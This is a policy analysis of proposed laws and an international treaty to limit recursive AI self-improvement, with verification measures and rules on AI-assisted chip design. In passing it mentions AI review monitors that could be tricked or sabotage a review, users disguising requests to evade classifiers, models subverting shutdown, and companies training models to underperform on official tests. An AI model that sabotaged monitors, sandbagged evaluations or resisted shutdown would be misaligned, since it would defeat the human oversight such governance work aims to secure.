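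The condition for lifting the ban is also loose. Congress could prolong the ban indefinitely by never funding the agency, or a friendly administration could end it within months by approving weak safeguards. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, prefers a scientific test. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he backs a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. That condition is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but someone would still have to decide when the research was finished.

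Khanna's bill was still a plan at the end of September, when Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described it as forthcoming. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Khanna would almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. The Senate has been unreceptive so far. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

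Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a harsher bill. It would ban superintelligent systems and those with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and would pause all advanced AI development until a new regulator was operating. Violators could face 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The pause avoids the problem of defining self-improvement because it also covers human research, but it would stop much work unrelated to the feedback loop.

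### California's pause and its speed limit

On 7 December, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes it as a pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. Press accounts do not specify how long the pause would last, which companies it would cover, what the penalty would be, who would enforce it, or what would end it. A companion bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators drawn from a system set up under an earlier bill, probably SB 813. McNerney announced in a press release that the Legislature had passed SB 813, a framework for independent risk assessments.

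Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced the same day, would cap the share of compute that companies devote to self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on their compute use, and independent evaluators would check them. The bill has no set condition for lifting the limits, since the office could loosen them as it saw fit.

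Accounts of Becker's bill conflict on when its limits would apply. The report of 7 December describes limits that apply from the start, but the next day's report says the office could act only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. This second version is close to the threshold that the Institute for Progress favours. Under it, companies could spend months disputing the finding while research continued.

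Becker said his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, but he didn't name them. If regulators update the list, a sixth company could speed up while those five are capped. When it overtook one of them, it would take that lab's place on the list, leaving the replaced lab free to speed up. A threshold based on compute or revenue would avoid this rotation.

If both California bills pass in 2027, they would normally take effect in January 2028, or sooner if two thirds of each house voted to treat them as urgent. Some members of AI Futures Project expect aggressive limits to be needed before 2028, so the laws could come too late to slow AI self-improvement.

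Congress could also override state laws. A draft federal bill from June would stop states from regulating the development of any AI model for three years, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The legislators who objected came from 42 states. One frontier developer proposed a softer version the same month, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and block the states from adding more. Either plan would probably void McNerney's pause and Becker's caps.

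### Five activities and two meanings of self-improvement

On 7 December, Focal News defined recursive self-improvement as AI systems building more capable successors, without specifying whether people take part. The next day it defined the term as AI improving itself "without human intervention". Both definitions are reasonable, but a ban based on the first would affect most of the research at a frontier company, while a ban based on the second would affect almost none of it.

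The table applies both meanings to five activities. Khanna's ban and McNerney's pause could each use either meaning, depending on the final text. The last column assumes that Becker's limits apply from the start.

| Activity | Ban on AI improving itself without people | Ban on AI helping to build better AI | Becker's cap and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes an engineer's code | Allowed | Banned if the code is for training or research | Uses little of the cap; a new model may have to wait |
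| A model filters training data automatically | Probably allowed, since people run the training | Banned | Probably counts towards the cap; a new model must wait |
| A model tunes how chips operate | Unclear | Banned if those chips do AI research | Unclear |
| Agents run experiments that a person approves | Allowed | Banned | Counts towards the cap; a new model may have to wait |
| A model trains its successor unaided | Banned | Banned | Allowed within the cap, once the wait is over |

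Chip tuning is hard to classify under the narrow meaning of self-improvement. A model that rewrites the low-level code it runs on, without supervision, makes itself faster and cheaper to run. Its weights stay the same, and it can do more work per hour but no new kinds of work. Whether this counts as improvement depends on whether the law defines improvement by capability or by speed, and speed also matters to the feedback loop.

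Experiments that a person approves matter most, because AI companies work roughly this way now. A narrow ban would allow these experiments, so it would hardly slow progress today. Companies could also easily comply without real oversight. A researcher who approved 400 experiments in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to understand a training method. A law could require the person to make a specified decision, such as choosing the hypothesis, but an auditor would then have to establish who really thought of it.

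The broad ban would slow Anthropic by roughly 23 to 38 per cent, by the earlier calculation from METR's figures, and would forbid the way the company now writes most of its code. Dario Amodei's legislative outline proposes a compromise between these extremes, which is to delay the use of new models.

Khanna's wording would ban a kind of model, while McNerney's would pause the development of a technology, a difference the table does not show. People building an automated researcher but not yet running it might therefore break McNerney's rule but not Khanna's.

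Becker's bill limits quantity, so it does not need a sharp line between helping and replacing researchers. But it would allow the most alarming of the five activities, a model training its successor unaided, as long as the model was old enough and the work fitted within the cap. In the 8 December account, the emergency services office does have a power to restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, and using it could close that gap.

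Congress could also measure AI self-improvement before defining it. A bipartisan bill from Congressman Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track it. The bill would restrict nothing, but figures on how much research AI does without human review would help a later Congress write a definition that matches what companies do.

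### What the law already requires

California already regulates how developers manage the risks of models they use only internally. *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of any of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

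None of this limits AI research, except where a company has promised in its own framework to limit it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Evading a developer's control counts as a relevant incident only if it could lead to harm on that scale. A company would not have to report anything just because it doubled the pace of its research. Before passing the bill, the Legislature also dropped a requirement for outside audits.

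SB 53's compute threshold is outdated. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but according to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must then go beyond disclosure and assess and reduce such risks, including those that arise during development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but it has no comparable power to stop the provider's researchers from using the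 same model in San Francisco.

Proposed federal rules also focus on harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July draft, uses nearly the same thresholds of deaths and damage as California. An earlier draft would have added audits by licensed outside organisations and a $1 million penalty per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that even that draft drew objections from the industry.

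State officials are also using the courts. Focal News reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its model tests. Lau and colleagues note that Florida went further, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Such an order could restrict research sooner than any of the bills, but it would bind only one company.

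### Whether a legal line would hold

Unlike a company policy, a law can bind competitors and punish individuals. Binding competitors answers the complaint in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic spent about $1 million on chips and data centres every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of that size would do little to deter a company like it. The threat of prison, however, gives engineers a strong reason to refuse an illegal order and managers a strong reason not to give one.

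Vagueness is the most serious objection to a criminal ban. American courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand or that give police and prosecutors too much discretion. Khanna's bill partly avoids this problem, since a prosecutor would not need to define self-improvement to prove that someone switched off a log or a kill switch. The core ban is more vulnerable to this objection because it would apply before the new agency had written its rules, so companies would have the least guidance while everything was forbidden. Congress could fix this by listing banned activities in the statute, with examples, and letting the agency amend the list.

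The broad meaning would also cover ordinary software work. A programmer at a frontier company who asks a model to fix a bug in a billing system is not speeding up AI research, but the same programmer might fix a training script an hour later. Limiting the law to a few very large developers would protect start-ups and universities, but not that programmer. Becker's approach of counting compute suits this problem better, since a few bug fixes would use very little of the compute allowed under a cap.

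Companies might also move the work. California can regulate researchers in San Francisco, but it is less clear whether the state can regulate an experiment that someone in Seattle starts on chips in Texas. Companies could not avoid a federal law by moving to another state, and leaving the United States would be much harder because most AI compute is there and new data centres take a long time to build. Foreign developers would still gain ground, which is why Khanna's bill also asks the administration to pursue enforceable agreements with China and other adversaries.

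Any ban would probably face free speech challenges. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. A rule against running a self-improving system on a company's own chips fits that reasoning fairly well. A pause on "development" is more vulnerable if it stops people from writing or publishing code that nobody has run. Even Becker's monthly reports could be challenged, because in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate content such as hate speech. The state would have a better case for requiring reports on compute, since those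 figures are more factual than opinions about hate speech.

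## An international ban on AI research and how compliance could be checked

A national law leaves foreign developers free to carry on, so some people who want to slow AI research want an agreement between governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Member states would limit the size of training runs and ban certain kinds of AI research. The research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because each government has to convince the others that nobody on its territory is secretly testing a better algorithm.

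The authors accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### Why the draft limits both chips and research

The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that they use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster would be poorly suited to training a forbidden model.

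Without a research ban, better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it with approval. After about eight years it would take 10^22, and the developer would not have to tell anyone. At the sixfold pace in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, these periods shrink to about two and a half years and five years. A single discovery can also cause a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

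A research ban without chip limits would fail for a different reason. Developers could keep training larger models with methods that everyone already knows.

The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training one model across many scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would stay legal as long as it did not make general models more capable. A technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to forbid. Member states could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Like the pause in Bernie Sanders' bill, the ban would cover research by people as well as by AI, so nobody would have to define self-improvement.

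### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures in four groups. Eight target secret projects and include spying, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations, such as today's AI companies, whose legal work is close to the forbidden kind. These include embedded auditors and monitoring of chip design tools and factories. Five check what happens on declared chips. The last three are meant to stop people from building or spreading models that can do AI research, and from spreading secret algorithms and data.

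Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most likely to expose a secret project. Scher would model rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also void any contract that forbids reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A project with 500 staff is much more likely to produce an informant than a team of five at a military base.

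An AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at declared companies. It would report only apparent violations, such as a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. The inspectors would still need proof that the system reads everything, that nobody can trick it, and that it does not sabotage the review.

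Classifiers like those on Fable 5 could also monitor how people use AI models by checking prompts, answers and the software tools a model operates. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses their classifiers look for, but would find it hard to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers check every request. Users may also disguise their requests.

Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for methods that nobody knew before the agreement. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If that cluster is monitored, the review should reveal the new method. Inspectors might never find the original research, but the review would remove much of the reason for doing it. A country with a large hidden data centre could avoid this check.

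Governments could start whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work soon. They could also require several employees at each company to sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, though Scher expects these to be useless against a competent cheat. Automated code review needs more work, and checks on how chips are used need the most. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Counters built into chips to record the number of operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to hide their activity. Until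 better methods exist, the draft relies on on-site inspectors, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

### Research that fits on eight chips

Much AI research needs very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. About half needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Under the draft agreement, anyone could own 16 H100s without declaring them.

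Training a frontier model takes far more hardware, perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The table shows what different numbers of chips make possible, alongside rough judgements by Scher and colleagues, and by Scher alone, of how easily a foreign government could find the chips.

| H100s or equivalent | What they make possible | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|
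| 8 | About half of the 36 innovations | No known method finds all such clusters |
| 16 | The largest cluster an owner need not declare | Probably low |
| 1,000 | A typical innovation in 2028, if past trends continue | Unclear |
| 10,000 | Training some frontier models | Probably good |
| 100,000 | Training the largest models | Very good |

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, most later large-scale tests, and everything that companies keep secret, so the research used more compute than the papers report. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year, so a typical innovation might need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

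Researchers also have to find out whether an idea that works in a small experiment still works in a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared old and new training methods at several sizes. Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Both help more at large scale. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs in one small comparison and 29 times as efficient in a larger one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times, but this figure is much less certain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

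A secret team with eight chips might therefore discover something important without realising it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, where it made little difference, and it became valuable only as models grew. If most important ideas are like this, the draft's chip limits would also stay effective for longer than the earlier calculation suggests. Gundlach and colleagues think the past decade's better algorithms may have made very small training runs only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times at the frontier.

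This is only partly reassuring. Researchers may first notice such ideas in small experiments, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges, and a government could then test the best ones in a hidden data centre. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a treaty meant to last decades, they might look for methods suited to small runs instead, and they would have plenty of time to do so.

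Still, a ban could work without catching everyone. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, the four years in the earlier calculation would become about 42, even at 10 per cent. The slowdown could be much smaller if a well-funded state project carried on.

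### When governments can no longer watch the researchers

Governments can check compliance by monitoring researchers, as long as people still do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. If 50 well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.

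Automated research removes this advantage. A secret project would need a capable model and some chips but hardly any experts, so it would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a small cluster. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett (2026) explains that a developer has no known way to prove it has deleted every copy, partly because ordinary training creates many copies. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including clusters much too small to train it.

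Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models did not obviously do enough AI research to create this problem. That judgement is now out of date, because Anthropic's models have reached the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. People still direct much of the research, so monitoring them remains useful, but a treaty signed now would also need to monitor model use from the start.

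One of Scher's measures would keep future models from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of their training data. This would make them much less useful as programming assistants and would not affect models that already exist.

Automating AI research would make monitoring easier in one respect, because recording everything an AI agent does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a person does. Inspectors could search the complete logs of an automated researcher running on monitored chips, but they could not demand access to a human researcher's thoughts.

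### Missiles, chemicals and secrets

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent. The two countries distrusted each other deeply, yet allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But START limited missiles, bombers and warheads, which are large and easy to count. It is good evidence that rivals might let each other inspect large data centres, but much weaker evidence about checking small experiments.

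Uranium and plutonium leave traces that nuclear inspectors can find long afterwards, whereas an AI researcher can erase an experiment in minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency also monitors over 700 declared facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Even physical evidence doesn't guarantee compliance, however. The agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused and later built nuclear weapons.

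The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to what a research ban would need. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work in a serious dispute.

The draft AI agreement includes a weaker version of this idea. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But an inspection would require the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Each could still use its intelligence agencies to look for violations, and the draft allows members to respond to a violation with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military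 force. Ambiguous evidence would therefore be dangerous, because a government might bomb a data centre that was complying with the agreement.

Secrecy laws are a precedent for restricting the research itself. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or even using some inventions. These laws show that a democracy can restrict dangerous knowledge. But they were meant to protect the government's own weapons work, not to stop it, and neither required the United States to prove to a rival that the research had ended.

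The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests may be the most useful precedent. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were too hard to detect. Governments could likewise ban large training runs first and add research restrictions as verification improves. The drawback is that algorithms would keep getting better in the meantime.

### What privacy and open science would lose

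Inspectors might want monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where staff cannot bring phones, and regular interviews. Scher also considers lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. In an authoritarian country, officials could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher warns of repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and regards whistleblower programmes as one of the least intrusive options.

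Universities would have much to lose. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many academics work on the kind of small, cheap experiments that could produce a forbidden algorithm. An exemption for small projects would protect them, but it would allow much of the research the treaty is meant to stop. Reviewing papers before publication would be less severe than a ban, but it would slow a field whose members usually share results and code freely. In the United States, it would raise questions about free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the secrecy law.

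Baker and colleagues would protect privacy by limiting oversight to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This would leave hobbyists and most academics alone, but inspectors would miss the eight-chip experiments. Any research ban must either intrude on many harmless projects or miss some dangerous ones.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. That argument is convincing only to people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports preparing to restrain AI, though he worries that many international schemes would themselves concentrate power.

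### The argument about rival countries

Many politicians think a limit in one country would only help its rivals. According to Baker and colleagues, lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. Scher and colleagues largely agree that a limit in one country would help its rivals. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but the rest of the world carried on, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

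Some evidence supports AI Futures Project's reply that a leader who stops also leaves less for others to copy. Competitors can follow much more easily once someone else has shown that a method works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

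*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a country six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, a figure from AI Futures Project. The paper calculates that this would require about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress to come from copying, but it does not establish that the real share is this high. If the share were much lower, the follower would catch up in less than a year.

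Even if the reply is right, the time gained is limited, because a follower with its own researchers eventually overtakes a leader that stands still. In Gan's simulation, a waiting period on new models in the leading country reduced the risk of a catastrophe caused by that country but increased the risk for the world. The delay came late, when the follower could catch up with very capable but less safe models. This is a serious problem for a country that adopts a waiting period while its nearest rival keeps racing.

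A mutual pause avoids that problem but becomes harder to sustain. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can advance. In Gan's example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, it remains worthwhile until about month 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, it isn't worthwhile even at the start. These illustrative figures leave out the security risk of letting in a rival's inspectors. They suggest that a halt lasting decades would need limits on new chips, and the draft agreement lets its council cap annual production.

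Carlsmith questions whether each side would want to cheat. Suppose a government believes the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it races ahead alone, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the rival is racing, the government has reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so the government may well prefer to hold back as well. Verification then mainly has to reassure two governments that already want to stop. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would see no reason to hold back, whatever its rival did.

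## Limiting the use of AI in chip design

Chip design may be easier to police than AI research, because a company can't use a new chip design until one of a handful of factories makes it, while a small team can test a new algorithm on eight hidden chips. OpenAI has already used its models to help design its first chip, Jalapeño, which it and its partner Broadcom unveiled in June 2026 and plan to start installing by the end of the year.

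### From a specification to a finished chip

A chip project starts with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do and how much power it may use. Architects choose the main parts, such as the units that multiply matrices, and decide how data will move between them. Engineers then write the logic as code at "register-transfer level" (RTL), which describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a list of logic gates. During layout, other programs place the gates and connect them with wires, following a design kit in which the factory describes what it can make.

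Engineers check throughout that the logic is correct and that signals arrive on time. They then send the final files to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes test chips, the designers check them for faults, and mass production follows. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the design time for the most advanced chips at 18 to 36 months. The latest generation costs $600–650 million to design, and 50 to 70 per cent of that pays for labour.

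AI was first used in this process to choose settings. In 2021 Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip design software, launched Cerebrus, a program that runs the synthesis and layout tools repeatedly and learns which of their thousands of settings give the best circuit. According to the blog youngju.dev (2026), Cadence reports improvements of 10 to 20 per cent in power, performance and area, the usual measures of a circuit's quality.

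Language models can now also write and rewrite RTL, which engineers used to do by hand. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that Cadence and the other two suppliers, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell AI agents for chip design. The agents are largely built on Nvidia's software, and all of them still rely on the older design tools. Cadence calls its agent "fully autonomous" (Evertiq, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, 2026), but that is a sales description, not a test result.

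### Measured gains and company claims

The longest dispute about AI in chip design concerns AlphaChip, a Google system that learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three versions of its AI chip, the TPU. In a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties. Outsiders can't check that result, and standard licences for design software forbid customers from publishing such comparisons.

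*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the public version of AlphaChip on other designs. Goldie and colleagues had objected that an earlier test skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips, and used far too little compute. The new test therefore used Google's pre-trained model and about ten times as many processes collecting experience. It compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. Annealing gave shorter wiring in seven of nine cases, and AlphaChip did better on timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases that involved larger designs. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and Cadence's commercial program fewer than three.

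Both sides may be right, since AlphaChip could work well on Google's chips after training on earlier ones and still do poorly elsewhere. *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum instead of a correction, but by November 2025 Google had still not released all the data and code. Both sides also have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip design company, and Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys. A regulator who had to prove how much AI had improved a layout could face a similar dispute.

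Google's AlphaEvolve changes a chip's logic instead of its layout. A language model proposes changes to code, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. DeepMind acknowledged that ordinary synthesis tools had found the same saving independently.

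OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures so far. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI estimates that its models' changes shrank the circuits in Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13 per cent and those in its matrix unit by about 10 per cent. One multiplier shrank by about 15 per cent and now takes one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. OpenAI also worked with AMD, a rival of Nvidia, to improve important blocks of AMD's leading AI chip by up to 14 per cent. This took less than five months, and OpenAI says it would normally take about a year. AMD has already used some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

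These figures apply to parts of a chip. If the two units took up 40 per cent of Jalapeño, for example, the savings would free only 4 to 5 per cent of the chip. The figures also come from the company that sells the models, though AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is good evidence that those changes work.

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from design to production, while Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* considers 18 to 24 months fast for such a chip. But the nine months cover only the time from the first RTL to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome (2026), and *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that AI had saved weeks, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), so most of the speed probably came from elsewhere. Shan and colleagues also tested the chip and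 found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they could compare it with. This outside test measured the whole chip, so it can't separate the models' contribution from that of OpenAI's and Broadcom's engineers.

Other companies promise much more. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini, wants to shorten chip design from years to weeks. Investors valued it at $4 billion in January 2026, when it had fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. The investors included Nvidia's venture arm, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026). On 30 September Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys' design software as an expert would. An engineer will set a goal, and agents will run the tools, change the design and return a checked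 result for review, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese site DoNews. So far these are plans, and Ricursive's valuation reflects only what investors expect.

### One rule and one chip project

Suppose a law forbids designing a chip faster than an H100 with any general-purpose AI model that scores above a set level on a chip design test. Suppose also that a company has just started a two-year project to design such a chip.

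A law limiting the use of AI in chip design would forbid a company's architects from asking a model to compare several ways of arranging the memory in the first months of a project, although that request looks like many other technical questions. Later, it would forbid an engineer from using the newest models to design a smaller multiplier. But OpenAI began its work on Jalapeño in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the law would have to set its threshold below GPT-4o to prevent similar gains. Anyone can now download better models than GPT-4o and run them privately.

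At the layout stage, the company uses Cerebrus, which the law permits because it isn't a general-purpose model. Extending the law to every program that learns would ban software that chip designers have used since 2021. The broader law would still permit annealing, which did better than AlphaChip in most of the wiring tests.

The company also buys ready-made blocks from other firms, as is common in chip design, and one of them may contain a circuit that AI designed for a phone. The law would therefore have to cover every block in the chip, whoever designed it. Near the end of the project, engineers want to use a model to look for bugs. An exemption for checking seems sensible because it would help prevent faulty chips, but a model that finds a timing fault can usually also suggest a faster circuit.

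The capability test would be another weak point. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (2026) reports that existing tests mainly check whether a model's code is valid, not whether it produces a better circuit, and offers 36 circuits for models to improve. In OpenAI's tests on small processors, a model that designed one from scratch could leave out features that a real product might need, which may have raised its score. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official test.

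If Congress exempted chips that only run finished models, those chips could still add to research compute, because automated researchers are finished models too. They could also handle customers' requests, which would free other chips for training. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, is not designed for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### Who would notice a breach

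Three groups of companies could police the rule, and each sees a different part of the work.

| Who checks | What they see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design software firms | Who holds a licence, and what the firms' own agents do | Whether a person or another company's model wrote the code |
| Factories | Who receives a design kit, and the complete final design | How the designers arrived at it |
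| AI companies | Requests, answers and files that pass through their models | The finished chip, and any use of downloaded models |

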